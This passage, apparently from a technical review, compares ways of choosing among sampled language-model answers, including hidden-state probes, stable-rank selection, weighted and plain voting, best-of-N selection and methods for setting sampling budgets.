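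Xi and colleagues measured selection accuracy with up to 32 samples. For Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, their probe's accuracy stayed at 77.8% when the number of samples increased from 16 to 32, while majority voting gained 0.3 points and oracle accuracy gained 1.9. The gap between the probe and the oracle grew from 2.4 points with two samples to 10.1 with 32.

The probe's within-question AUROC is 0.743, so by the two-sample formula it should get about half of the oracle's gain from a second sample (2 × 0.743 − 1 = 0.49). With 32 samples, it gets only about a third (4.9 of 15.0 points). The oracle's further gains come mostly from questions that the generator rarely gets right, where a probe has to reject many wrong answers to find a correct one.

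The clearest decline for a score based on hidden states comes from a method without training. Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, tested selection by stable rank, which measures how many directions a response's hidden states spread over:

stable rank = (s_1² + s_2² + …) / s_1²

Here s_1, s_2 and so on are the singular values of the table of hidden states, which measure its size along perpendicular directions, with s_1 the largest. The stable rank is 1 if all the hidden states lie along one direction, and 10 if they spread equally over ten perpendicular directions.

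Marina and colleagues drew up to 99 samples per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the factual question sets PopQA and HotpotQA and on MATH500. Returning the response with the highest stable rank did clearly worse than majority voting, and adding samples sometimes lowered its accuracy. They suggest that a long, elaborate wrong response can have a high stable rank while a short correct one has a low rank, so drawing more samples produces more extreme outliers. A trained probe may not decline in the same way, because stable rank is computed without correctness labels.

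### Why weighted voting resists false positives

In a weighted vote, a single high score matters less as more answers are sampled. With many samples, the answer with the largest product of frequency and average score wins.

Suppose the correct answer gets 40% of the votes, one wrong answer gets 50%, and other wrong answers share the remaining 10%. Suppose also that Probe 1's low, medium and high scores are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, so correct samples average 0.59 and incorrect ones 0.42. Vote share times average score is then 0.4 × 0.59 = 0.236 for the correct answer and 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.21 for the leading wrong answer. With many samples, weighted voting is therefore right almost every time, while plain voting is wrong almost every time. Best-of-N selection with the same probe is right 25% of the time.

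The protection depends on limiting how much one sample can count. Taubenfeld and colleagues weight each sample by exp(s/τ), where s is its score. With scores between 0 and 1, the largest weight can be at most 7.4 times the smallest if τ = 0.5, but nearly 500 million times if τ = 0.05, which again lets a single false positive decide the result.

There is also a reason to give high scores extra weight. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) shows that with two possible answers and independent voters, the best weight for a voter who is right with probability x is log(x / (1 − x)). A voter with x = 0.9 should count 5.4 times as much as one with x = 0.6. But this weight grows without limit as x approaches 1. When probe scores are used as x, a wrong answer scored 0.999 counts as much as 17 samples scored 0.6. The rule therefore works well only if the probe's highest scores are accurate.

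Weighted voting can't select a correct answer that is very rare. If 1% of samples are correct and score 1, while 60% share a wrong answer that scores 0.5, the wrong answer wins by 0.30 to 0.01. Best-of-N selection needs only one correct sample, so with 300 samples it would succeed 95% of the time. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, weighted voting can fail on such questions with any number of samples, even if every score is accurate. Best-of-N selection is therefore the better choice when the scorer is accurate, but a weighted vote is better if the scorer makes occasional confident mistakes.

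Marina and colleagues trained decision trees to rank the distinct answers to a question, using each answer's frequency, its length, its similarity to the other answers and two measures of how consistent the reasoning was. They trained on sample sets of different sizes so that the ranker would work at different values of N. On PopQA, the ranker was more accurate with 18 samples than a plain vote with 99. When both used 99 samples, the ranker's relative improvement in accuracy over voting was 6.8% on PopQA, 8.0% on HotpotQA and 3.6% on MATH500. The ranker didn't use the generator's hidden states, but a probe's score could be added as another feature.

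### Spending a fixed sampling budget

Rescoring a sample with the same probe gives the same number, so the practical choice is how many samples to draw for each question.

Accuracy rises most with the first few extra samples. On MATH, averaged over the three generators, SWIFT gained 8.6 points from the first three extra samples, 4.2 from the next 12 and 1.1 from the next 48. A probe can help with only two samples, which is too few for voting to help. With more samples, a weighted vote is usually the safer choice, and it can match a plain vote that uses more samples. With Gemma2-9B on MATH, Taubenfeld and colleagues got higher accuracy from a weighted vote over eight samples than from a plain vote over 30.

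Drawing the same number of samples for every question also wastes some samples. The gain from a second sample is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the generator's chance of answering the question correctly, so a second sample is nearly useless on questions that the generator almost always or almost never gets right. Conditional voting avoids some of this waste by drawing no further samples when the first answer scores well.

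If wrong answers are harmful, the best number of samples can be very small, even ignoring the compute needed to generate them. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) studies models that rewrite a program until it passes a set of unit tests, and calculates that the best number of attempts is at most three. When a wrong program does ten times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number for almost all models is zero, which means not using the model at all.

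Iyengar recommends using a small pilot with correctness labels, typically 8 to 64 samples per task, to choose the number of samples. The method, SPLIT, estimates task difficulty and the score distributions of correct and incorrect answers, then predicts the accuracy of each possible plan. Its choices came within 0.8 points of the best plan in hindsight, while every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. SPLIT has to separate score differences within tasks from those between tasks. For software repairs by AI agents, the AUROC was 0.79 when pooled across tasks and 0.75 within tasks, so SPLIT adjusts for each task's typical score before estimating what additional samples would add.
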